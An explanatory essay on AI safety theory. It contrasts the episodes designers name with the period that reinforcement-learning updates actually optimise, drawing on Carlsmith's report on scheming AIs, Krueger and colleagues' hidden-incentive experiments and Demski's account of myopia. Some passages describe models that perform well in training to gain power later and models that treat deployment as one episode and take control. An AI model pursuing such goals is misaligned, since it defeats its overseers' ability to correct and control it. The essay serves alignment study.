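# Intuitive and incentivized episodes: the period an AI agent's training really pressures it to optimise

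## What an episode is in training, and two meanings of the word

In reinforcement learning, a method that developers use to train many AI systems, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted so that actions which earned more reward become more common. Developers usually divide this process into episodes, which are stretches of activity with a beginning and an end, such as one game, one conversation or one attempt at a programming task. Training often pressures a system to do well only within each episode, but calling a stretch of activity an episode doesn't guarantee this. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, distinguishes two meanings of the word. The *intuitive episode* is the unit that developers choose to call an episode. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which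 training actually pressures the system to optimise.

An example from Carlsmith's report shows how the two could differ. Each day, an AI agent can either take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, which is the same system apart from any changes training has made in the meantime. The designers call each day an episode. On any single day, taking earns 1 point more than giving. The agent gets 11 points rather than 10 if a gift has arrived from the day before, and 1 rather than 0 if none has. But over a hundred days, an agent that always takes collects 100 points, while one that always gives collects 990, because a gift arrives every day but the first.

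If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, whatever the designers say. Giving brings in more reward over the whole of training, but Carlsmith thinks that with at least some algorithms, this doesn't mean training will reinforce giving. When Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a game of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, the outcome varied with the algorithm. So to predict whether training will push the agent to give, one has to know how the algorithm uses rewards as well as what the payoffs are.

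### How training uses reward

An agent's environment is everything that responds to its actions, such as a chessboard and an opponent, a shopping website, or a computer with a command line. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that may be zero.

The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. For each situation, the policy gives every available action a probability, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and the probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. *SAPO* (2026), a paper on training language models over many turns, gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. On each turn the model writes its reasoning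 and a command, but only the command goes to the environment, which returns the next state. Feedback in such settings is often sparse, and a reward for the outcome arrives when the attempt ends.

Delay of this sort creates a problem of credit. If a chess program wins on move 40, some of its earlier moves deserve more of the credit than others, and the final reward does not identify them. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for how much later reward to count towards each action. The total that it counts is the action's return, and a common formula for it is

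Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward that follows the action at step t, rₜ₊₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps late adds 7.29 to the return. The same reward would add the full 10 with γ at 1 and nothing with γ at 0, where only the immediate reward counts. The sum ordinarily stops at the end of the episode, so where the designers end an episode determines which rewards the formula includes.

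After the agent has acted for a while, the algorithm updates the parameters. In the simplest kind of update, each action becomes more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Other algorithms keep a running estimate of how much each action is worth and have the agent mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In both cases the updated agent then produces new actions and rewards in the environment, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. Reward shapes behaviour only through these updates, so the agent need not want reward or even represent it. How training changes the agent depends on which rewards enter the update for which actions.

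Textbooks define an episode as the stretch of interaction from a starting state to a terminal state, after which the environment returns to a starting state. Carlsmith points out that such definitions leave open how to choose the two states. Some tasks seem to have natural endpoints. A game of chess, for example, ends in mate, resignation or a draw. In other tasks, the designer has to choose. In a standard exercise, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. One designer might end the episode whenever the pole falls and give 1 point for every step that it stays up. Another might treat the task as a single endless process with no episodes, subtract 1 point for each fall and give less weight to later falls. Both schemes favour the agent that balances the pole longest.

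The textbook account also assumes that each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. Carlsmith's example breaks that assumption, because what the agent finds on Tuesday depends on whether it gave on Monday. The designers could still call a day an episode and write the training code accordingly.

### The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode

Carlsmith describes the intuitive episode as a natural-seeming unit of time, with reward at its end, that the designers have decided to call an episode. For a chess program, that might be a game. For a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of its replies shape the reward, it might be an interaction with a user. His description refers to convenience and custom but not to how the algorithm works. If two teams ran identical training, but one called each game an episode and the other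 called each match of ten games an episode, the difference in naming would not change any of the model's parameters.

The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after a model's action over which training directly pressures the model to care about that action's consequences. It depends entirely on the mechanics of training. Designers can choose it by choosing an algorithm and its settings, but they can also be mistaken about it. Carlsmith admits that an exact definition is tricky, and a commenter on the forum version of Carlsmith's text calls the concept confused.

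The two periods can differ by design. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wanted language models that learn from failed attempts. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task, such as a board of the puzzle game MineSweeper, and stops once it succeeds. They call each attempt an episode. Every attempt starts from the same initial state. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next one.

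Ordinary training would credit an action only with reward from the same attempt. LaMer adds reward from later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt of delay. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, with no discounting within an attempt. A move in a failed first attempt then gets a return of 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds, and 0.36 if only the third does. Under ordinary training it would get nothing. LaMer can therefore reinforce a first attempt that fails but uncovers useful information. The period that training pressures the model to optimise covers up to three of what the paper calls episodes.

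LaMer raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on a simulated web shop, using the same number of attempts per update as ordinary training. These gains come from the whole method, including the reflections, so they do not measure the effect of the longer period alone. However, the formula for the return is enough to show that the period is longer.

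*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, which need not match a transcript. Developers might, for example, train a model to finish a task and then report honestly whether it cheated. If the report earns a separate reward, it is a separate episode, even when it directly follows the task. Conversely, if work from many transcripts jointly determines one reward, all of it belongs to one episode. This usage is much closer to the incentivized episode than to the intuitive one, though Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as a period of time rather than a set of actions.

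Most uses of the word, in Carlsmith's judgement, remain closer to the intuitive sense, and three features of ordinary training make it easy to equate the two:

- Reward comes at the end of the unit.
- The environment resets between one unit and the next.
- Actions in one unit have no obvious way of affecting outcomes in another.

Each of these can mislead. Attempts in LaMer typically end with a signal of success or failure, and each starts from the same state as the one before, but training pressures the model to optimise across all of them.

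### Why the difference matters

A designer who misidentifies this period will misjudge which sacrifices and long-range strategies training rewards. Krueger and colleagues describe a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by predicting better or by changing the users, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Changing the users raises the score only later, once the audience has changed. An algorithm that credits each recommendation only with its immediate result would be expected not to reward this strategy, but one that responds to results over weeks may reinforce it, even if the score is computed in the same way.

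Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present, meaning that the behaviour would raise performance, from one that is revealed, meaning that the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. In the example of the agent and its daily choice, the incentive to give is present from the start, but whether it is revealed depends on the algorithm. They warn that "seemingly innocuous changes to the learning algorithm" can reveal it. One possible remedy is to make the learner myopic, so that it pursues only immediate reward, but they found this "non-trivial to implement".

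The opposite mistake is also possible. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 LessWrong post written mainly by a user named Anders, considers several copies of a model working on one codebase during training. Developers would probably reward each copy for its own subtask, since a score for the whole project is less informative about any particular action. A copy that stops to help another then gives up some of its own reward so the other can earn more, much like the agent that gives away its point. A designer who took the whole project to be the incentivized episode would expect training to encourage such help, but training discourages it if the algorithm credits each copy only for its own subtask.

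The length of the period also affects how much damage a misaligned system could do. Redwood Research considers a model that cares only about reward on its current episode. If that reward arrives once the model has built a single training environment, the model probably couldn't irreversibly disempower people before then. If the model treats its entire deployment as one long episode, taking control becomes a much more plausible way to get high reward. A safety argument that relies on short episodes therefore needs evidence that the incentivized episodes are short. Carlsmith, who uses "episode" for the incentivized kind throughout his report, worried that readers would revert to the intuitive sense and draw "inappropriate comfort" about the time horizons that training encourages.

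The underlying question is older than Carlsmith's terms. Wei Dai (2019) asked it in a discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post about AI systems that only answer questions. A commenter named Ofer had imagined an algorithm that checks at the end of each episode whether the model achieved its goal, and replaces all the model's parameters with random ones only if the model failed. Each check concerns only the current episode, but a model lasts only if it keeps succeeding. After a very long run, one should therefore expect a model whose behaviour also secures success in future episodes.

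Wei Dai replied that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps, did not seem to work this way, because an update from a single episode should move away from parameters that do worse in that episode in order to do better in later ones. He asked how one could tell in general which learning algorithms produce "episodic optimizers" and which produce "cross-episodic optimizers". Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested calling the problem "non-myopia" and noted that it can arise in two ways. Training may explicitly reward performance across episodes, or a model may develop goals that extend to later episodes even though training never rewarded this.

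Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, answered that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimising reward per episode, taking the conditions at the start of each episode as fixed. In Carlsmith's example, that would mean treating Monday's gift as fixed when Tuesday's choice is reinforced. Wei Dai pressed for a procedure for sorting algorithms into the two kinds without running or simulating them. Christiano saw no mechanical way to do it. He wrote that in most cases people have some argument that an algorithm optimises the reward of the episode, and the answer depends on the details of that argument.

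## What it means for training to pressure a model over a period

To check whether an algorithm optimises reward over some period, we must first decide what counts as pressure to do so. For a model acting at a time t1, Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the period after t1 that training "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". Punishing the model here means updating it in a way that makes its behaviour less likely, and the model need not feel or notice anything. Carlsmith uses "reward" for whatever feedback signal determines the updates, so the definition also applies to training outside reinforcement learning.

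### Actions, consequences and updates

Carlsmith illustrates the causal chain in the definition with gold coins. The model acts at t1 and, as a result, has a certain number of coins at t5. That number influences how training updates the model's parameters at t6. Carlsmith calls this causal sensitivity, and it requires the consequence to happen before the update. If a supervisor instead predicts the coins at t2 and training updates the model at t3, Carlsmith does not count the update as sensitive to t5, even if the prediction is very good.

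The updates must not only depend causally on a later consequence, but also count it for or against the action that caused it. In the game where an agent can take 1 point or give 10 to the next day's agent, a gift on Monday raises Tuesday's reward, so any update that uses Tuesday's reward depends causally on what the agent did on Monday. But if the algorithm counts Tuesday's reward only towards Tuesday's action, Monday's decision gets no credit for the gift. Carlsmith includes this condition in a later passage about month-long episodes, where the updates depend on later consequences "in a manner that directly punishes the model for ignoring those consequences".

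The dates of training set an upper limit on the period. Suppose, as Carlsmith does, that training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023. The incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because no update can reflect anything that happens after 1 July. The limit is shorter for later actions, so an update could reflect at most one month of consequences for an action on 1 June. If the algorithm credits each action only with reward from the same day, the period may be no longer than a day throughout training. Carlsmith also points out that no training process on Earth could directly punish a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

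Strictly speaking, the incentivized episode starts anew with each action, while an intuitive episode is a block of time with a fixed start and end. If a task gives a model ten minutes to collect gold coins, training counts nine minutes of consequences for an action at the end of minute one, but only one minute for an action at the end of minute nine. Calling the whole ten minutes the incentivized episode is shorthand for saying that no action gets credit for anything that happens after the ten minutes end.

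In this coin-collecting task, Carlsmith's other main case, a coin that the model picks up in minute eleven has no effect on any update, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to get it. Training might still produce a model whose goal is to collect as many coins as possible over all time. That model would also collect coins during the first ten minutes, and it could earn as much reward as a model whose goal was limited to those ten minutes.

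Training can still penalise the longer-term goal in some situations. Suppose that in minute eight the model can either pick up 5 coins or build a machine that will produce 500 coins from minute eleven onwards. A model that builds the machine finishes the task with 5 fewer coins, and the updates make that choice less common because they don't take the 500 later coins into account. A model that wants coins for ever will therefore lose reward whenever it gives up coins in the first ten minutes to get more later. Carlsmith makes an exception for a model that understands its training and deliberately performs well in it for the sake of its later goals.

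### Where the boundary is hard to draw

Carlsmith accepts that if training on the ten-minute task reliably produced models that wanted coins for ever, one could say that it incentivized this goal. This might happen because gradient descent may favour simple solutions as well as rewarding ones, and "coins over all time" may be in some sense a simpler goal than "coins in the next ten minutes". But he denies that this would be direct pressure, because a model with the shorter-term goal and the same abilities could earn the same reward, and nothing that happens after ten minutes influences the updates. That model could go on ignoring minute eleven "without gradient descent pushing it to stop".

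These two reasons no longer support the same conclusion if the longer-term goal earns more reward. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. One is that the longer-term goal may be simpler, which leaves the model more capacity for finding coins. Suppose a model that wants coins for ever collects 52 in ten minutes, and one that wants coins only for those ten minutes collects 50. The updates will favour the first model, even though they were influenced only by coins collected within the ten minutes.

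The other possibility is that developers create the effect on purpose. For example, they might want a model to pursue a company's long-term profit. They can't wait years for the results, so they reward it now for actions that seem likely to raise profit later. The model might learn only to please them, but if their judgement is good enough, the model that earns the most reward might be one that pursues long-term profit.

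Carlsmith concedes that in both situations "direct pressure" towards the longer-term goal starts to sound like the right description. He still classes the goal as beyond-episode, because it concerns a time whose events cannot affect the updates. So when his two reasons conflict, he follows the causal one. He admits here that a precise definition might be tricky, and he encourages others to look for one but does not attempt it himself.

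For Carlsmith, the incentivized episode depends only on what the training updates respond to. It does not depend on what kind of model the process tends to produce, or on whether some goals earn extra reward for reasons unrelated to their later effects. In the coin task, the incentivized episode is ten minutes long, even if every trained model has the goal of getting coins forever.

### The "incentivizing episode" objection

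The comment that calls the concept confused is the only one beneath Carlsmith's section on the forum LessWrong, and Carlsmith has not replied to it there. The commenter mainly objects to the phrase "by definition". Carlsmith describes the incentivized episode as a period beyond which we know by definition that training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences. The commenter replies that there is no such period, and that we know by definition only that events after training ends cannot affect the updates. This tells us which events do the incentivizing, but not what they incentivize. We can expect training to encourage a model to care about the episode, but we cannot assume that it encourages nothing else. The commenter would therefore prefer the name "incentivizing episode".

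To show how the two might differ, the commenter imagines developers who try to make a model care about what happens after some time t. They could reward behaviour that suggests such caring or, with superb interpretability tools, the internal activity that constitutes it. Nothing that happened after t would influence these rewards, so on Carlsmith's definition the training would not directly pressure the model to care about later times, even though that would be the training's whole purpose. The commenter considers a definition with this result misleading at best, and probably "broken". The example is contrived, as the commenter admits, but similar effects might arise by accident and be harder to notice.

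The commenter also doubts that directness matters. Events in the episode cause an update, which changes how the model behaves both inside and outside the episode. The effect on later behaviour is just as direct, but harder for us to predict. The commenter thinks the important factor is how robustly good performance in the episode goes together with caring about later times. Similarly, keeping a number x small also keeps x² small, and it makes no difference which of the two one manipulates.

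The commenter therefore distinguishes a constraint from a pressure. Training would constrain a model to have a longer-term goal if the model could not perform well without one, which may be rare. It pressures the model towards such a goal if good performance only makes the goal more likely, which the commenter does not expect to be rare. The commenter is less sure how often this pressure would favour longer-term goals over goals confined to the episode.

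Much of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity. "Pressure to care about later consequences" can mean pressure that those consequences exert by influencing the updates, or pressure from any source towards caring about them. Carlsmith's causal test excludes the first kind beyond the incentivized episode but cannot exclude the second, as his own example of long-term profit shows. The commenter seems right about this. "Incentivizing episode" would also be a more accurate name, since the test picks out the events that shape the updates, not everything the updates encourage.

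Carlsmith had already conceded part of the point when he discussed long-term profit. The objection is more serious for a later passage, quoted by the commenter, where Carlsmith gives what he considers the most salient reason not to expect beyond-episode goals to arise naturally, which is that, by definition, the updates do not directly pressure the model to have them. If this refers only to pressure from later consequences, it is true but gives little reassurance, because other pressures might still favour such goals, and how often they do is an empirical question. The commenter allows that the practical implications may be slight if the conclusion only changes from "this can't happen, by definition" to "this will be rare".

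Another part of Carlsmith's argument still holds. Except for models that perform well deliberately, training will tend to select against a model that sacrifices reward within the episode for something later, whatever we call the period.

Directness also matters more than the comparison with x and x² suggests, because the square of a small number is always small, but a model can appear to care about the long term without doing so. Carlsmith notes that a model rewarded for seeming to promote long-term profit may learn to optimise its supervisors' assessments instead. The supervisors may also judge correctly that a plan will make the company successful in three years but fail to see that it will harm other people. An update made three years later could reflect that harm, but one based on today's judgement cannot. The commenter could accept this, since a correlation that fails in such cases is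 not robust. But it means that developers who reward signs of a long-term goal need evidence that the signs are reliable, because later events will not correct the training if they are not.

Carlsmith suggests that one could view this method as a deliberate attempt at goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal other than the one the reward specifies. The label is slightly awkward because, on this view, the specified goal always lies within the episode, so a goal that the developers chose and worked to instil counts as misgeneralized. Carlsmith adds that this depends on how we want to use our terms.

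### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues describe incentives without referring to directness. An incentive that is present counts as revealed if a capable, well-trained learner would come to show the incentivised behaviour more often than chance, and as hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

Suppose the designers of their news recommender call each recommendation an episode. The incentive to drive away unpredictable readers is present, but it should remain hidden if the algorithm adjusts each recommendation only in response to the click that follows. The intuitive and incentivized episodes would then both be a single recommendation.

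Suppose the designers also run several recommenders side by side, compare their accuracy every few weeks, and replace the worst with copies of the best. They still call each recommendation an episode. But a recommender that drives away unpredictable readers in the first week will be more accurate in the third, and so more likely to survive the comparison. This slower process can reveal the incentive, in which case the incentivized episode has grown from one recommendation to several weeks. The system might still not pursue the incentive, because it may be too difficult to learn which articles drive readers away, or there may be an easier way to raise accuracy, such as changing the remaining readers' interests.

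The two kinds of episode therefore differ in which incentives training reveals, but only the incentives the system pursues can be observed, so behaviour is an imperfect guide. A recommender that keeps all its readers may have been under no pressure to lose them, or it may have failed to learn how. Krueger and colleagues list limited capacity, insufficient training and chance as possible reasons for this failure. To reduce the problem, they built extremely simple test environments where they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive that training revealed. A recommender that loses readers is also ambiguous, because it may lose them incidentally even when training hides the incentive to do so.

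Krueger and colleagues' concept only roughly matches Carlsmith's, because whether an incentive is revealed depends on what a learner would come to do, not on how the updates brought this about. For example, models in the coin task might be able to leave a machine running after the ten minutes end, at no disadvantage to themselves, and it would keep producing coins. If we measure performance by coins over all time, there is an incentive to leave it running. Training might produce models that do so more often than chance, simply because "coins over all time" is an easy goal to learn. By their definition the incentive would then be revealed, but Carlsmith would say there was no direct pressure. In this respect their vocabulary is closer to the commenter's view than to Carlsmith's.

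### How much each decision values each reward

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, distinguishes independence between episodes from myopia. Episodes are independent if nothing the agent does in one affects another. Myopia concerns how far ahead the agent looks when it makes a decision. If episodes are independent, the agent gains nothing from a strategy that spans several of them, so it loses nothing by being myopic about later ones.

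An agent can be myopic even when its actions affect later episodes, and developers may want it to be. For example, they may want a system that forecasts a series of events to make each forecast as accurate as it can. They would not want it to make a worse forecast today to influence events so that tomorrow's are easier to predict. Such a system can use everything it remembers about the past and still disregard future rewards.

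Demski represents these possibilities with a function, fₙ(i), that gives the weight decision n is supposed to place on reward i. He calls this a generalized objective. An ordinary objective gives each reward the same weight in every decision, but a generalized one can give Tuesday's reward full weight in Tuesday's decision and none in Monday's. In what Demski calls absolute myopia, fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. In episodic myopia, it is 1 when the decision and the reward belong to the same episode and 0 otherwise.

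Suppose that the game of taking and giving lasts for three days, with one decision a day and no gift waiting on the first. On day n, an agent that gives instead of taking lowers that day's reward by 1 and raises the next day's by 10. So the value of giving, as decision n is supposed to count it, is

−fₙ(n) + 10fₙ(n+1)

On day 3 the second term is zero, because there is no fourth day to receive the gift. The table shows the value of giving on each day under three sets of weights.

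| Rewards that each decision counts | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That day's reward only | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rewards in the same episode, if days 1 and 2 form one episode and day 3 another | +9 | −1 | −1 |
| Rewards on all three days | +9 | +9 | −1 |

An agent that follows the first set of weights always takes, and collects 3 points. With the second set it gives only on day 1, so it gets nothing on day 1, 11 points on day 2 and 1 on day 3, for a total of 12. With the third set it gives on days 1 and 2 and collects 21. The payoffs for giving and taking are the same in all three cases. With the second set, the agent switches from giving on day 1 to taking on day 2 only because an episode ends after day 2.

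Demski's general test for myopia is whether different decisions weight the same reward inconsistently. With the first set of weights, the decision on day 2 gives full weight to day 2's reward, but the decision on day 1 gives it none. Taking on day 1 was therefore right by day 1's weights, but by day 2's weights the agent should have given. This conflict doesn't arise when every decision weights all three rewards equally.

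The weights can also lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ, the next day's reward has γ times the weight of today's, so giving is worth −1 + 10γ on the first two days, and the agent should give if γ is above 0.1. Discounting also means the period may have no sharp end. In a longer game with γ at 0.9, a reward fifty days away would still have about half a percent of the weight of an immediate one. Any single figure for the period's length would depend partly on how small a weight one ignores.

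If gifts never arrived, the days would be independent and these differences would disappear. Giving would lose the agent a point and gain it nothing, so it would always take under all three sets of weights. Watching an agent in independent episodes therefore cannot show whether its training would favour sacrifices for later episodes if such sacrifices began to bring later gains.

A system with absolute myopia can still influence the world. Some forecasts help cause what they predict. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, the system could choose the one it expected to score best. It would then be shaping events, but only to increase its current reward. Demski notes that his weights do not rule this out.

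The weights also describe only what an agent is supposed to value when it makes each decision. Demski leaves open whether a training procedure can produce an agent that decides this way. Setting γ to 0 puts the first set of weights into the formula for the return. But when Krueger and colleagues did this with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of each action's value, some of their agents still learned to cooperate with their future selves.

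## Giving up reward today for more tomorrow: what two learning algorithms do

Krueger and colleagues used a variant of the prisoner's dilemma as their test game. In the usual dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this variant, a single agent plays each round against its own choice from the round before. Cooperating and defecting correspond to giving and taking in Carlsmith's example, and we can call each round a day here too.

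The reward on any day is

R = I(yesterday cooperated) + β·I(cooperate today) − 1/2

Here I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The number β sets what cooperating today does to today's reward. In the main experiments β is −1/2, so cooperating costs half a point today and adds a full point tomorrow. This gives four possible payoffs:

| | Defect today | Cooperate today |
|---|---|---|
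| Cooperated yesterday | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defected yesterday | −1/2 | −1 |

In both rows, defecting gives half a point more than cooperating. But an agent that always defects gets −1/2 a day, while one that always cooperates gets 0.

The agent receives no observations, so it cannot see what it did yesterday, and its whole policy is a single probability of cooperating. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so that only the same day's reward counts, and tested whether the agent would defect, as a myopic learner should. An agent passes if it defects on most days and fails if it cooperates on most days, because cooperation shows that training has revealed an incentive that setting γ to 0 was supposed to hide.

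### Why a plain policy gradient learns to defect

Algorithms that make an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it are called policy gradients, and the simplest of them is REINFORCE. Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates today, and q the probability that it cooperated yesterday. Its expected reward today is

q − p/2 − 1/2

With γ at 0, REINFORCE adjusts p in the direction that raises expected reward while q stays fixed. A small increase in p lowers expected reward by half the size of that increase. This holds for every value of q, so the update favours defection whatever the agent did yesterday.

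The slope is different for the agent's average reward over a long run. An agent that keeps the same p day after day also cooperated yesterday with probability p. Replacing q with p gives an average reward of

p − p/2 − 1/2 = p/2 − 1/2

which rises with p at a slope of +1/2. The two slopes differ by exactly 1, the point that cooperating today adds to tomorrow's reward. REINFORCE leaves this point out because it arrives as part of tomorrow's starting conditions, and with γ at 0 nothing connects it to today's action.

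REINFORCE never computes these slopes. It works from one day's action and reward at a time, and single days can push the wrong way. Suppose p is 0.1 and the agent defected yesterday. If it defects again it gets −1/2, and because the reward is negative, the update makes defection slightly less likely. The log-odds of cooperating, which are the logarithm of p/(1−p), rise by 0.05 times the learning rate, the setting that fixes the size of each update. If the agent cooperates instead, it gets −1, and the log-odds fall by 0.9 times the learning rate. Defection happens nine times as often, so the average change is

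0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.9 = −0.045

times the learning rate. The general formula is −p(1−p)/2, which is negative for every p between 0 and 1.

The same calculation applies to the agent that can take 1 point or give 10. If it gives with probability p today and gave with probability q yesterday, its expected reward today is 10q + 1 − p. With q fixed, the slope in p is −1. When q equals p, the long-run average is 1 + 9p and the slope is +9. REINFORCE follows the first slope, which would still be −1 if giving brought the next day's agent 1,000 points.

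As in the giving game, a large enough γ would make training favour cooperation, but here the threshold is 1/2 instead of 0.1. Changing β changes how cooperating affects today's reward. At β = 0, cooperating loses no reward today, and the plain update on average pushes the agent neither towards cooperation nor away from it, although cooperating still raises later reward. At β = 1/2, cooperating raises reward on the same day as well as the next. Krueger and colleagues ran both variants to distinguish a systematic bias towards cooperation from chance or poor optimisation.

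The experiments match the derivation. With learning rates drawn from the range 0.01 to 1, plain REINFORCE agents passed the test, and the hidden incentive was "almost never revealed". Agents often failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst agents in a large group with copies of the best.

### Unexpectedly good days

Carlsmith discussed this kind of case with Paul Christiano and two other alignment researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah. He came away thinking that plain policy gradients favour taking, but one detail still puzzled him. Many versions of the algorithm subtract a baseline from the reward, so that training reinforces an action only if it turned out better than expected. If the agent cannot tell whether a gift has arrived, and gifts arrive on half of all days, its expected reward is 5 for giving and 6 for taking.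 On a day with a gift, it receives 10 for giving or 11 for taking, much more than expected. The puzzle is whether this surprise might reinforce giving, since past giving is what leads to good days.

It does not, on average, because the surprise reinforces whichever action the agent takes on the good day. That action may equally well be taking. If the agent gives with probability 1/2, a natural baseline is its average reward, 5.5. The reward minus the baseline is then:

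| | Agent gives | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Gift has arrived | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| No gift | −5.5 | −4.5 |

On a good day, both actions become more likely when chosen, but the probability of taking increases more. On a bad day, both become less likely when chosen, and the probability of giving decreases more. Taking is 1 point ahead in each row. The gift adds 10 to both columns, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

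This applies even to an agent that already gives on 90% of days, and so has most of its good surprises after giving, because REINFORCE makes a smaller adjustment after a common action than after a rare one. For the same surprise, the adjustment towards giving has a size of 0.1 and happens 90% of the time, while the adjustment towards taking has a size of 0.9 and happens 10% of the time, so the two cancel on average. Any amount added to both actions' rewards cancels in the same way, which is why subtracting a baseline doesn't ordinarily change the direction of the average update.

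The cancellation holds only on average. One good day on which the agent happens to give moves it towards giving, and if the learning rate is high, a run of such days could move it a long way. A better baseline reduces this noise. Some algorithms train a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward, and use its prediction as the baseline. If the critic's input included whether a gift had arrived, the baseline could be near 10.5 on good days and 0.5 on bad ones. The differences between reward and baseline would then shrink to about half a point.

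A baseline that depends on today's action can distort the update. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a widely used method for language models, in which the model produces several samples for the same prompt and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. This causes no problem as long as the samples don't affect one another. But if the method were applied to five consecutive days of the giving game, a gift on Monday would raise Tuesday's reward by 10, and so raise Monday's baseline, the average of the other four days, by 2.5. Giving on Monday would then look 3.5 points worse than taking, rather than 1 point worse, because the update counts the gift's later benefit against it.

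Correlation between today's action and yesterday's can also break the cancellation, but memory alone is not enough. Suppose the agent reads a note of what it did yesterday and tends to do the same again, so that its actions on successive days are strongly correlated. If the note records that it gave yesterday, the gift is there whether it gives or takes today, and a correct update compares the two actions given that note. Taking still earns 1 point more, as it does when the note records that it took.

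The problem arises when the update doesn't account for the link between the two days' actions. Suppose the agent draws one random number on Monday and reuses it on Tuesday, so that it either gives on both days or takes on both, but the training code treats the two actions as independent draws. On Tuesday, an agent that gives always finds a gift, and one that takes never does. The update therefore compares a reward of 10 for giving with 1 for taking, a difference of +9. Monday's choice contributes −1, so the combined effect of the two days favours giving. Something similar would happen if the agent used its note but the training code calculated the probabilities as if there were no note.

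Carlsmith wrote that he would want to understand a training process much better before concluding that it had no incentive to optimise across episodes. A correctly computed policy gradient with γ at 0 creates no such incentive. His caution is still reasonable, because this result depends on how the code draws actions and calculates baselines, which can't be determined from the reward function.

### How averaging past rewards can favour cooperation

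In the version of Q-learning that Krueger and colleagues tested, the estimated value of each action is the average of the rewards the agent has received on days when it took that action. The agent usually chooses the action with the higher average, but one time in ten it picks at random, so it keeps trying both. With γ at 0, the estimate doesn't include rewards from later days, so the algorithm looks as myopic as REINFORCE.

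Let x be the fraction of the agent's cooperative days that followed a cooperative day, and y the fraction of its defecting days that did. From the payoffs, the two averages are

- x − 1 for cooperating
- y − 1/2 for defecting

So cooperation has the higher average whenever x − y is greater than 1/2. If yesterday's action had nothing to do with today's, x and y would be equal and defection's average would be half a point higher. But a Q-learner repeats an action as long as that action's average stays higher, so most of its cooperative days follow cooperative days, and most of its defections follow defections.

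To see how large the effect can be, suppose the agent cooperates 95% of the time for 100 days and 5% of the time for another 100 days, with each day's choice independent of the others in the same period.

| | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative period | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| Mostly defecting period | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both periods together | −0.095 | −0.405 |

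Defecting earns half a point more in each period, but cooperating has the higher average when the periods are pooled. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because nearly all the cooperative days come from the period when rewards were high and nearly all the defections from the period when they were low. REINFORCE avoids this mistake because each of its updates uses only the current action probabilities, whereas a Q-learner's averages mix days when it was behaving differently.

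Such an agent alternates between periods of cooperating and defecting. During a cooperative period it sometimes defects at random and earns 1/2, which raises its average reward for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the agent starts to defect. The first defection earns 1/2, but each one after it earns −1/2, so the average for defecting soon drops and the agent goes back to cooperating. The two averages stay close together.

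Krueger and colleagues saw this pattern in 10 of 30 runs. In those runs the agent cooperated most of the time, and both averages stayed around −0.07. This figure is enough to recover the agent's behaviour. If x − 1 and y − 1/2 are both −0.07, then x is 0.93 and y is 0.43, which puts x − y exactly at the threshold of 1/2. An agent that cooperates on a fraction p of days must also satisfy

p = 0.93p + 0.43(1 − p)

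because every day is also some other day's yesterday. The solution is p = 0.86, in line with the cooperation rates of 80 to 90% that Krueger and colleagues observed. In the other 20 runs the agent learned to defect, with averages of about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. These correspond to an x of 0.08 and a y of 0.05. The two are almost equal, so defection kept nearly all of its half-point lead.

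The result depended on how the agents started. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and receiving −1/2, and set the day before the first to cooperation. Without a start like this, the agents always learned to defect. The payoffs suggest that an agent can get stuck defecting if it first tries cooperating after a defection. That attempt earns −1, while defecting never earns less than −1/2, so the average reward for cooperating starts well below the lowest possible average for defecting. Only a lucky series of random choices could then lead the agent to cooperate.

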